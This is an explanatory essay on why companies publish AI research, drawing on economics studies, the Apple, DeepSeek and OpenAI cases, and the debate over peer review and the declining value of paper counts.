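# Why Companies Publish AI Research Papers

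## How company papers differ from university papers

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ large numbers of researchers, many of whom write scientific papers much as university professors do. A company paper is a research paper with at least one author who works for a firm. It may appear in a journal, at a conference or on a public website, where anyone can read it, including people at rival firms. Drug, chemical and electronics companies published such papers decades before the current AI boom, and economists have puzzled for almost as long over why a firm would pay for salaries, equipment and failed experiments, then give the results away.

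Economists use the word spillover for knowledge that one firm pays for and others use without paying. In a famous AI example, Google's 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, a neural network design that OpenAI went on to use for its GPT language models. Publishing also ends secrecy at once and can rule out a later patent. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022), a review of the research, found that firms publish anyway, and not only in science-heavy industries.

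For a university the puzzle hardly arises, because publishing is a large part of what it pays its researchers to do.

### Kinds of company paper

Company researchers publish in several forms, and the form affects how far an outsider can trust the contents.

Independent experts check a peer-reviewed paper before publication. In computer science, the most prestigious outlets are usually conferences rather than journals. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, three or four referees score each submission, whether from a company or a university, without knowing who wrote it. The organisers then accept or reject it. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) gathered those scores in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. Papers averaging below 5 rarely got in and most averaging above 7 did, while acceptance between those scores involved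 a good deal of luck.

A preprint is a complete paper that the authors post on a public server before or instead of peer review. Posting takes days, while conference publication takes months, and the date helps the authors show that they had the idea first. A technical report is a document a company releases about its own model or system without outside peer review. The company chooses what to include, and no referee can delay its release until the authors run a missing experiment.

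An applied-system paper describes an AI system that the firm runs in a product or its own operations, such as software that picks videos for a streaming site or flags suspicious card payments. It can take any of the forms above. It can often report how real customers responded to a change, which few university teams could measure. But outsiders cannot rerun the experiment because they don't have the firm's customers or data.

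### From draft to release

Professors can usually post a paper as soon as they finish it, because nobody at the university normally has to approve it. However, a university may ask staff to report inventions that it could patent, and a company that sponsors the work often has a contractual right to read the draft first.

Researchers at a company need permission to publish. Firms seldom disclose their procedures, and the order of the steps varies, but the authors' manager usually reviews the draft first, checking that the work is sound and that the draft doesn't reveal product plans. The manager may also send it to colleagues for an internal scientific review. Patent staff then decide whether the firm should file an application before the paper appears. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before filing generally loses the right to a patent, while US law allows a year after publication to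 file. Lawyers check for personal data, datasets used in breach of their licences, and information the firm has promised customers or partners to keep confidential. Releasing the code or the trained model often requires separate approval.

Company reviews take time, and conference deadlines are fixed. In December 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company required two weeks to review a paper. Any reviewer can also ask the authors to cut a passage or drop the paper. Several AI labs have tightened their rules in recent years. A university author who writes with company colleagues has to wait for the same approvals.

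### Publish or perish, and what companies pay for

Academics call the pressure to publish steadily "publish or perish." New PhDs compete for university posts largely on their lists of papers. In the United States, an assistant professor then has around six years to build a record that earns tenure, a permanent post, and usually has to leave if they fall short. When awarding grants, funding agencies also consider what an applicant has already published in an area, which makes it hard for researchers to change subject.

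Scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it public first, so a researcher who keeps a finding quiet may get no credit if somebody else publishes it a month later. Peer recognition partly makes up for the money that universities do not pay.

Companies pay researchers for what their work does for the firm. A researcher can earn a promotion by improving a product, cutting the cost of running a model or producing a patent, and can do well for years without publishing a paper. Some managers do reward publications, because a list of papers is an easy way to monitor people whose work is hard to judge from outside. Rotolo and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the biopharmaceutical industry by Liu and Stuart, in which laboratory employees who published more received larger year-end bonuses and more of the firm's resources. Papers also matter in hiring. Miserocchi and colleagues reproduce Amazon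 and Google advertisements for research scientists that list a publication record among the preferred qualifications.

### How far the two overlap

*Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) is the best direct comparison of scientists' work in universities and firms. It uses a 2003 US government survey that put the same questions to 5,018 scientists with doctorates, 3,187 in universities and 1,831 in firms. It compares the two groups on the nature of their research, their job conditions, their preferences and how they made results public.

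| Sauermann and Stephan's measure | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly basic research | 70% | 6% |
| Mainly applied research | 28% | 58% |
| Mainly development | 2% | 36% |
| "Very satisfied" with independence | 78% | 51% |
| Consider independence "very important" | 81% | 61% |
| At least one paper in five years | 92% | 62% |
| Average number of papers in five years | 12 | 3.5 |
| At least one patent application in five years | 16% | 50% |
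| Attended a professional meeting in the past year | 87% | 74% |

The widest gap between industrial and university scientists is in how much of their research is basic, meaning done to gain knowledge for its own sake. The gap in publishing is smaller than the stereotype suggests. Most industrial scientists published something, though far less than university scientists did. Industry also paid about $25,000 a year more.

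Company scientists publish less than university scientists partly because they do more development, which turns existing knowledge into materials and devices and rarely leads to a paper. To allow for this, Sauermann and Stephan predicted how likely the same person, doing applied research ten years after the doctorate, would be to publish and to apply for a patent in each sector. A biomedical scientist had an 88% chance of publishing within five years in industry and a 94% chance in a university, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a physicist, the figures were 84% and 97%. The biomedical scientist had a 48% chance of applying for a patent in industry and a 12% chance in a university. So firms seem to differ from universities more in how much they patent than in whether they let people publish at all.

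Economists use the term "taste for science" for a researcher's preference, apart from pay, for choosing problems, publishing results and winning recognition from peers. An older line of theory assumed that all scientists share this taste, so firms have to pay extra to make up for restricting it. The survey suggests that people in industry care somewhat less about independence and more about salary. People with these preferences may choose industry, or working in industry may change what they value, but a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

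The evidence is old, and the sample contained no computer scientists. Publication rates also varied by field. In industry, 71% of life scientists had published, compared with 54% of physical scientists. I would not apply the exact percentages to AI, but the overlap itself probably holds there too.

### Paper counts are losing value

Counting papers is a good way to measure researchers only if papers are hard to write. AI tools have weakened that condition, and in theoretical computer science they have done so quickly. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers produced almost entirely by AI tools, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. The blogger siddevic asks in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* what a paper is worth if a model can produce it from one simple prompt.

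Conference organisers have started to respond. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, hid authors' names from reviewers for its 2026 edition, according to its *Call for Papers*. For 2027 its programme committee adopted experimental rules under which submissions are public and carry the authors' names, nobody may submit more than five, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee gave its reason in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), which is that people can now write papers on important problems without understanding them. Despite the cap, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. For 2027, the organisers of ICLR have limited each author to 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major AI conference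 to one.

Hiring may change too. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. No department has to follow the proposal, but it comes from people who sit on such committees, and a company recruiter who reads publication lists has the same problem.

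### How much AI research comes from companies

The figure usually cited comes from Miserocchi and colleagues, who write that over 45% of AI papers at academic conferences involve researchers from industry. Their chart of the trend covers computer science conferences as a whole, so the number may describe a wider field than AI. In the same chart, the share of papers with an author from Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM peaks at roughly a tenth.

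In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and followed 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

The share of researchers who work at companies has thus grown much faster than the share of papers that come from companies. One reason is that people who leave universities write fewer papers afterwards. Another is that Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher from their first paper onward, so an engineer who published twice as a student and never again stays in the total. They also count every employer outside universities and colleges as industry, including hospitals.

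The gap between 45% and 32% comes mostly from how each team counted papers. Miserocchi and colleagues count a paper as industry's if at least one author works at a company. Under that rule, which bibliometricians call full counting, a paper by four professors and one Google employee counts entirely as industry's. Fractional counting divides each paper among the organisations behind it. For example, suppose that out of twenty papers, companies wrote three alone, universities wrote eleven alone, and one company and one university wrote each of the other six together. Full counting gives industry nine of the twenty, or 45%. Fractional counting gives it three plus half of the six joint papers, for a total of six, or 30%.

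Akcigit and colleagues do not say how they classify papers with both company and university authors, so I cannot tell how much of the gap this explains. The two teams also study different sets of papers. One covers conferences worldwide, where companies are especially active, and the other covers papers of every kind by US researchers. The corporate share is lower still in older data that include journals. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, cite Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2021, which put the corporate share of peer-reviewed AI papers in the United States at 19.2%.

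In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared AI conference papers by university teams, company teams and mixed teams. University teams wrote most of them. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were about 74% more likely to be in the most cited 10%. University papers were more novel, as measured by how unusual their combinations of references were. In a separate list of 173 notable models, company teams produced 25 of those from 2022 and university teams produced two. The citation gap may be recent, since Färber and Tampakis mention an earlier study of 15,000 articles from 2004 to 2016 that found company and university papers about equal in quality.

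### Five motives for publishing

To find out why firms publish research, Rotolo and colleagues searched a large database of academic literature for studies of firms that publish. They screened the 7,805 results against fixed criteria and kept 118, then added 46 from the reference lists of those studies, for a total of 164. They went through each study sentence by sentence, looking for statements about why firms publish. Only 95 of the studies gave a reason, and the team grouped these reasons into five motives.

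The percentages below are shares of all 164 studies, and one study can name several motives. They show how often scholars mention a motive, which is a poor guide to how much it matters to firms. Most of the firm-level studies cover a single industry, typically pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals, so the ranking of motives could well be different for AI.

Access to outside knowledge is the most common reason for publishing, cited in 35.4% of the studies. University scientists share data and early results more readily with company researchers who also publish, and may shut out those who use others' work without publishing their own. A paper can also prompt outsiders to work on the firm's problem at their own expense. Hiring and keeping researchers is the next most common reason, at 33.5%. Publishing lets employees build a reputation outside the firm, and some accept lower pay in return,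 a pay cut known as the publishing discount.

Reputation appears in 26.8% of the studies. The idea is that a paper signals to outsiders something they cannot observe directly, because it takes resources to produce or can be checked. An investor who cannot judge a laboratory can at least see that a good journal accepted its work.

Another 20.7% mention intellectual property. Patent offices grant patents only on new ideas, so a firm can publish an idea to stop anyone else from patenting it, which is called defensive publication. The drug company Merck did this in 1994 when it released data on human gene sequences, which kept others from patenting genes that its heart and cholesterol drugs might need. Much of the work on this motive is theoretical, and it has the least empirical evidence behind it.

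The last motive, found in 17.1% of the studies, is selling products. Doctors trust a journal article more than a brochure, and regulators want published evidence. One study in the review found that each new drug approved in the US between 1999 and 2004 came with about 19 papers and 23 patents. Most AI products need no such approval, so this motive probably matters less in AI than in medicine.

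## The view that good researchers and good research need publication

Many AI researchers believe a company can't hire the best people unless it lets them publish. Some also believe research gets worse when nobody outside the company reads it. A manager who accepts only the claim about hiring will treat papers as a perk and allow only as many as hiring requires. One who accepts the claim about research will want papers even from staff who don't want to write them.

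### Publication as the price of talent

In the hiring argument, employers judge a researcher who has worked elsewhere by reading her papers, looking at who has built on them and asking around. Her papers stay public when she changes jobs, so her reputation moves with her. If her work was secret, a later employer sees a gap in her publication list, and the former colleagues who could vouch for her are usually not allowed to describe what she did.

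The publishing discount exists because a ban on publishing hurts a researcher's career. A firm has to lift its ban or pay her enough to accept it, and it has to pay more if most of her other offers come from firms that allow papers. A study cited by Rotolo and colleagues found this pattern in job offers to young biologists.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, told Business Insider in November 2016 that scientific careers depend on intellectual impact, and that if a company stops people from talking about their work, it will "basically ruin their career." His lab required its researchers to publish.

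Being unable to publish should hurt new PhDs most, because they lack the long record of papers that lets an established professor go a few years without publishing. In Bloomberg's *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015), Trevor Darrell, who managed a machine-learning research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the chance to keep publishing and stay present in the scientific community was the most important factor for top students choosing a job. The month the article appeared, Google announced a residency programme built around AI research and publication.

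US technology companies acted on this argument in the mid-2010s, when they hired many of the academics behind the early advances in machine learning. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that the firms let them keep publishing. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the firms lured academics with this promise and larger pay packages. Because the professors got both, the period is weak evidence about whether publishing or pay mattered more to them.

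The argument also depends on competition between employers. Albergotti reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, top AI firms began asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. If one firm bans papers, a candidate can go to a rival, but she has fewer places to go when most firms with enough computing power restrict them. Each firm then loses fewer candidates by keeping its ban. This retreat from publishing doesn't refute the talent argument, but it suggests that a firm that published only to match its rivals will restrict publication again when they do.

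### Apple lifts its ban

Apple is the best-known example of a company that banned AI papers and later lifted the ban. Complaints about its secrecy became public in October 2015, when Bloomberg interviewed academics about the company's hiring. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple's artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015), which relayed the interviews, Apple's researchers went to conferences but presented no papers, and didn't say who employed them unless asked directly. Graham Taylor, a machine-learning professor at the University of Guelph in Ontario, said Apple did not even let new AI recruits update their LinkedIn accounts.

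Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer at the University of Montreal, told Bloomberg that really strong people avoid closed environments and ask whom they will work with, whether they will stay part of the scientific community and how much freedom they will have. Rotolo and colleagues note that highly regarded researchers attract others who want to work with them. A firm whose publishing ban puts off one famous scientist may therefore lose several hires.

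In early December 2016, Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (now NeurIPS) in Barcelona that the company's AI researchers could now publish. One of his slides read "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes." Apple's first AI paper appeared within weeks. In *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, Reisinger (2016) reported that Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues had described a way to train image-recognition software on computer-generated pictures. They had submitted the paper on 15 November, about three weeks before the announcement. Apple had not said how it would decide which research to publish and which to keep secret.

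The ban's cost to Apple is harder to establish. *Apple to start publishing AI research to hasten deep learning*, a Bloomberg report that ran in the Daily Herald, said that the ban had made it harder to hire the best people and that Apple had bought AI start-ups to compensate. One of them, Turi, cost $200 million in 2016. But a start-up comes with software and products as well as staff, so only part of that price can count as a cost of secrecy.

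SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that Salakhutdinov said the aim was to attract and keep talent. Bloomberg, which relied on Twitter posts from the audience, did not attribute that reason to him, and Apple did not immediately comment. Most of the people who spoke publicly about Apple's hiring trouble were professors with a stake in openness or, like LeCun, recruiters for a competitor. None of them could know how many candidates had turned Apple down.

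Apple had also hired Salakhutdinov from Carnegie Mellon University in October 2016, before it announced any change. It may have promised him the new policy when he joined, which would fit the talent argument, but that is a guess. Secrecy wasn't the only obstacle. Academics had also pointed out that machine learning needs a lot of data, and Apple limited the customer data it collected for privacy reasons.

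### Papers as part of the research

Bloomberg also reported in 2016 that Apple had lost its early lead in voice assistants to Google and Amazon. Researchers said one reason was that Apple was unwilling to let its engineers publish, which made it harder for the company to draw on advances elsewhere. If they were right, publishing can help a company even if it attracts no recruits.

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher who has worked in several company labs, makes a broader case for publishing in *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish*. He agrees that papers help with hiring, and says publishing matters a great deal to him personally. But he considers it a major part of a researcher's work, and thinks labs make a big mistake when they treat it as a perk, like vacation time or office snacks, separate from "real work."

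Hertzmann is writing mainly about exploratory research, where nobody can tell in advance which projects will prove useful, and some of the best results come from projects that set out to do something else. Managers therefore can't direct it by requiring every project to end in a product. Without some other check, researchers may drift for years or persuade themselves that weak work is good, and Hertzmann thinks publication provides that check. He thinks research with a single fixed goal, such as putting a person on the moon, can succeed without papers.

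Writing for publication can improve research before anyone else reads the paper, because authors who have to explain their work to strangers discover missing steps in their reasoning and earlier work they had overlooked. Hertzmann recalls many occasions when he wanted to ignore a nagging question, or a closely related paper he found late, but had to deal with it because the work was going to peer review. Some of his more theoretical papers began as a general intuition, and he worked out the argument only as he wrote.

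Outside reviewers hold submitted work to a minimum standard. In 2004, Hertzmann and his colleagues submitted a paper to SIGGRAPH, a leading computer graphics conference. The reviewers rejected it, partly because it used a crude workaround for forces on the centre of mass, a detail the team had thought inessential. The team fixed the problem, the conference accepted the paper the following year, and Hertzmann considers the new version far better. He points out that a company would struggle to buy such criticism, since most professors would ignore the request.

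Hertzmann compares publishing with what he calls the whitepaper model, in which researchers write internal reports that only employees can read. Many managers would like this model because it gives the company a written record and keeps its secrets. Hertzmann expects it to produce much worse research on average. Researchers who doubt that anyone will read a report have little reason to test a method until they know when it fails, or to rewrite a vague explanation. If the company rewards people for filing reports, it will get a lot of lazy ones.

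Hertzmann does not compare labs that publish with labs that keep whitepapers. His evidence is his own career, including a summer at Interval Research, a lab that closed after eight years having achieved little. A firm could also fix some of the weaknesses of whitepapers by appointing internal referees and setting its own deadlines. But those referees work for the same employer as the author and may share her assumptions, and in a narrow specialty the firm may have nobody else who knows the subject.

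### How papers help colleagues find each other

Hertzmann also argues that publishing research openly is sometimes the best way to share information inside a company. He supports this with two second-hand stories.

The first is about the Kinect, a Microsoft device that let people play video games by moving their bodies. As Hertzmann heard it, a Microsoft vice-president had the idea for a game system without controllers around 2006. The team had a sensor that measured depth in real time, but couldn't reliably work out the position of a player's body. They looked online for papers on the problem and noticed that some of the best came from Microsoft Research, part of their own company.

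An internal database of projects would have kept the work from competitors, but Hertzmann thinks it would have failed completely to make the same connection. People find such databases tedious to fill in and frustrating to search, and a list of reports doesn't show who really understands a subject. An engineer with a problem will search the public literature anyway, which reviewers and readers have already partly sorted.

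The other story is about relational databases, which store information in linked tables. A researcher at IBM published the idea in 1970. In Hertzmann's version, nobody at IBM paid attention, but Larry Ellison read the paper and founded Oracle around it. IBM then realised it could compete and built its own product, Db2, which became very profitable. Hertzmann concludes that IBM profited from the technology only because it had published the paper.

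At least part of IBM had noticed the paper, since IBM researchers began building a relational prototype, System R, in 1974, three years before Ellison and two partners started the company that became Oracle. The story supports the opposite view about equally well, because IBM paid for the idea and published it, and a competitor brought a product to market first.

### Doing research in order to use other people's

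Economists reached a related view by asking why firms pay for basic research when others can benefit from the results. *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (Rosenberg, 1990) gives several answers. Firms sometimes make basic discoveries by accident while working on an applied problem, and those that plan far ahead can wait for a return. Taking part in a research community may also be the best way for a firm to stay in touch with it. Rotolo and colleagues use Rosenberg's description of basic research as an "admission ticket" to the knowledge that circulates in academic networks.

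Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explained why reading what others publish isn't enough for a firm. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know about related subjects. They cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal. In the same way, a company with nobody working on neural networks could have access to every paper about them and still not recognise the one that mattered to its products. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that firms do basic research partly so they can respond quickly when a competitor makes a major advance. They also warned that a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to catch up later.

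If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on up to 1,719 business units. They expected findings from basic science to be harder to absorb than those from applied science, because researchers in basic fields rarely have a firm's needs in mind. Research spending did rise more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. The exception was computer science, an applied field whose effect on spending resembled that of some basic sciences. They suggested that the field moved so fast that firms had to do more research to keep up.

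Cohen and Levinthal also found that firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on research where spillovers were greater, although the result was weaker under one of their statistical methods. One would expect spillovers to discourage research, but they argue that spillovers also give each firm more to learn from the others, if it does enough research of its own to understand their work. They cautioned that these industry results were not a direct test of their model.

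These arguments support doing research but not necessarily publishing it. In principle, a firm could employ excellent scientists and read all the published research without releasing any of its own. Rotolo and colleagues left Rosenberg's article out of their review because it does not explicitly deal with publishing.

Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge*, explains that much of what scientists know is tacit, meaning they have not written it down and perhaps could not. In AI, this might include which approaches failed or which settings make a training run collapse. Researchers barter this knowledge, and need a reason to think the other side has something to offer. A company's papers signal that it has tacit knowledge of its own and build the technical reputation it needs to take part. It can still choose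 which details to leave out. Before 2016, Apple's researchers could listen to every talk at a conference, but they had little to trade in conversation afterwards.

Hemmadi's interviews with company researchers contain some recent examples. In 2024 the Toronto AI company Cohere released Aya, a language model for 101 languages that it developed with thousands of independent researchers. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm, said some of its breakthroughs would have been impossible without open collaboration. What her team learned from Aya also improved a model that Cohere sells, although the company held back some of its training data. Nicolas Chapados, who ran a 55-person AI research group at the software company ServiceNow, said the group helps the company identify which of the many new AI developments are worth pursuing. This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorptive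 capacity. Hooker and Chapados were both describing the value of their own teams. Richard Socher, who ran the AI start-up You.com, told Hemmadi that publishing makes sense for a start-up only once it is profitable.

Learning from others may not be enough to keep a lab funded. In *Back to Basics*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied 4,736 firms between 1980 and 2006, using patent citations to companies' scientific papers. Firms whose inventions built on their own research invested more in research than firms that made less use of it. They conclude that corporate scientists must show that their recent work is useful for the company's own inventions to get further investment. Hertzmann similarly says that a lab devoted to pure research rarely survives once its company needs to cut costs.

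### Is peer review good enough?

Hertzmann's case relies partly on outside review, which is often unreliable, at ICLR and elsewhere. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees judge the same 166 submissions separately, and the committees disagreed on 43. Because each committee accepted only a minority of papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

Reviewers may also favour small, safe steps. They can easily check a modest improvement to a known method, while an ambitious idea gives them more to object to. Hertzmann himself lists incrementalism among the known flaws of peer review, along with demands for burdensome evaluations. A researcher whose bonus depends on accepted papers has a reason to split her work into small pieces. Hertzmann makes a similar complaint about the whitepaper model.

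He replies that review is useful despite these flaws, if a lab uses it well. He wants it to supply a bare minimum standard, an external deadline and comments from informed readers, and he opposes judging researchers by counting their papers. Even an unfair review can help authors who look for the problem behind it. He concedes that publication can become a goal in itself, and that a lab where this happens will produce publishable but useless research.

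That reply works for some of the benefits he claims. Authors who find a flaw in their argument while writing benefit whether or not the conference accepts the paper. The Kinect engineers could have found Microsoft's experts through preprints just as easily. But the preference for safe steps affects which projects people start, and Hertzmann leaves that problem to managers, who by his own account can't tell in advance which open-ended projects will succeed.

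Hertzmann's claim that writing is a form of thinking also assumes that researchers do the writing, which the organisers of STOC no longer take for granted. An author who leaves the writing to an AI tool may pass peer review without facing the gaps that he had to face.

The largest AI developers may also fall under his exception for moonshots. A company that has most of its researchers working on the next model has a clear goal and can measure progress with standard tests. Albergotti reported in early 2024 that OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work, and that Google had shared little about the inner workings of Gemini, its most advanced family of models. Both companies have continued to improve their models since then. However, Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the largest and most successful AI companies were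 building on work done at Google or in universities. If he is right, a closed lab can do well for years on ideas that others published. The harm from secrecy comes later and is spread across the whole field, so no single company has much reason to consider it.

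## The view that papers build a company's standing

Papers also reach people who will never work for the company, such as customers choosing a supplier, programmers deciding which tools to learn and officials writing rules. These people have trouble judging an AI company from outside, and its research is one of the few things they can inspect. On this view, a company publishes largely so that they will take it seriously. Some critics agree that papers win trust, but object that a company can use them to win trust it hasn't earned.

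### What makes a paper believable

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how people can convince strangers that they have a quality the strangers can't see. His main example was education. An employer can't directly see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, the employer can use the degree as evidence of ability. A signal works only if it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality than for those who have it. Advertisements mostly fail this test, because a company with a poor model can buy the same ones as a company with a good model.

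Publishing a fake result costs a company more than publishing a real one, mainly because of the risk of exposure. Suppose a reputation for good research would bring a start-up $10 million in business. A team with a real result can write it up for $200,000. A team without one would have to invent it, and exposure would cost the company $30 million in lost customers and staff. If the chance of exposure is one in two, the average loss is $15 million, more than the reputation would bring in. If the chance is one in five, the average loss is $6 million, and faking the result is profitable.

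A paper is more convincing when outsiders are likely to check its claims. A stranger can check a mathematical proof line by line, and anyone with suitable hardware can test a model that the company has released. Applied-system papers and technical reports are harder to check, although customers who can try the product will soon notice a large exaggeration. Authors also have a reason to resist exaggeration, even if their managers don't, because a bad paper stays on their record when they change jobs.

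### Who pays attention

Few customers read AI papers, but their engineers may, and the analysts and journalists whose advice they follow do. A run of good papers suggests that the supplier understands its own product and will be able to keep improving it.

Outside developers get more from a paper when the company releases code or a trained model with it. Those who learn a company's tools may write add-ons, report faults and recommend the tools to their employers. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that build open language models, which anyone can download. The projects ranged from volunteer groups to large technology companies. The developers gave social, economic and technological motives, including widening access to AI, promoting open science, building regional AI communities and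 serving more languages. They had some reason to stress public benefits, since they were describing their own work to researchers.

Company leaders can be blunter. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying he wanted everyone to use Llama, the company's family of open models, because the more people did, "the more the flywheel will spin" for improving it.

Releasing a model does not guarantee an audience. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 1% of models account for 99% of downloads, according to research that Linåker and colleagues cite. Developers there also tend to gather around a new model and then move on to the next, so a company that wants their attention has to keep publishing.

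Investors can seldom judge a technical claim themselves, but they can ask an expert to read the paper. Economists have tried to measure how share prices respond to companies' scientific work. Regulators often have to learn about AI systems from the people who build them, and an official may give more weight to a published scientist than to a lobbyist. The public hears about research mainly through a few dramatic demonstrations. In 2016 a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI lab, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, about six weeks after *Nature* published the company's paper on how it worked.

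Little-known companies have the most to gain from all these audiences. A company without a famous product or large customers to vouch for it can change its reputation with a single paper, while one more good paper from Google changes few people's opinion of Google. A little-known company also usually has less business to lose if a rival copies the idea.

### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company funded at first by its founder's hedge fund, is the clearest case. In May 2024 it released a model called V2 and a paper on how it worked. One new component, multi-head latent attention, cut memory use to 5–13% of what the usual design needed. DeepSeek could therefore charge about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and larger Chinese firms soon cut their own prices.

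Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek, but the chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought its V2 paper might be the best of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A former OpenAI employee used the paper's training setup for his own models, which is a stronger endorsement than praise because he had tested the method himself.

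The interviewer asked Liang how DeepSeek would keep an advantage if rivals could copy its design. Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection when technology changes quickly, and that the company's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang says that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything," that technical people get a sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that contributing earns the company respect. Liang called openness more a cultural matter than a commercial one. In the MR Online version, Liang says more cautiously that openness brings no "significant losses," and more directly that giving back "attracts talent." In both versions, Liang treats respect and recruitment as one benefit.

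Two years later, Liang had to convince investors. In July 2026, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that the company had completed its first fundraising round at a valuation of roughly $52 billion. It also described a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting in which Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and could still make money. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, described the remarks only as "widely attributed" to Liang.

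In the English text of *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), published on a personal website, Liang sees no benefit in closed source and says openness does not affect revenue. He says others would find it very hard to run the model as cheaply even if DeepSeek told them everything. He is also happy to help competitors, and names Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

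ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains how DeepSeek's free releases advertise its paid service. Companies can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines without paying, but many would rather pay DeepSeek to run the models for them, so business customers are its largest source of revenue.

Liang has an incentive to call openness harmless while he is raising money, but he took the same position in 2024, when DeepSeek had no plans to raise any. The company has also kept releasing its models. A stronger objection is that DeepSeek's experience may not apply to other companies. It was a newcomer competing on cost, and much of what Liang said concerns free models. A company that publishes papers but keeps its models private may earn less goodwill from developers.

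### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In 2026 OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google, partly through mathematics, to be seen as the maker of the most capable models. In February it published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test set by expert mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that at least five attempts were probably correct, and that experts had found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about.

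Around the start of August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credited ten more results on long-standing open problems to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model." The company launched GPT-6 Astra about a month later, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered the model's mathematical results as part of the launch, so the research had also served as an early demonstration of a product.

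The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described the August release as OpenAI's turn "to flex" after a similar display by Anthropic. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model solves most hard problems or only a few out of thousands. Some mathematicians made a more serious complaint, which Howlett reported within a week in the *Scientific American* article *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

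OpenAI's release on 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts presenting solutions or progress on 372 problems, all from a model it had not released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers could work out a success rate, which they could not do in August. The model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

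OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 8 October it had also revised more than a dozen manuscripts (Signal Desk, *‘Pure insanity’*, 2026, summarising *The Verge*). OpenAI had translated 300 of the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. It said some of the results without a Lean version might have problems, which it would fix quickly.

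Proofs are a nearly ideal signal, because a reader can check one without trusting OpenAI or having access to its model. The Lean versions make checking much easier, although someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians have to check the remaining manuscripts, and there are too few of them to read hundreds of specialised papers quickly. OpenAI's quick withdrawal probably did its reputation little harm, but the errors found in two days are weak evidence of how many remain. Outsiders also can't check claims about the model, such as how little prompting it needed, until they can use it.

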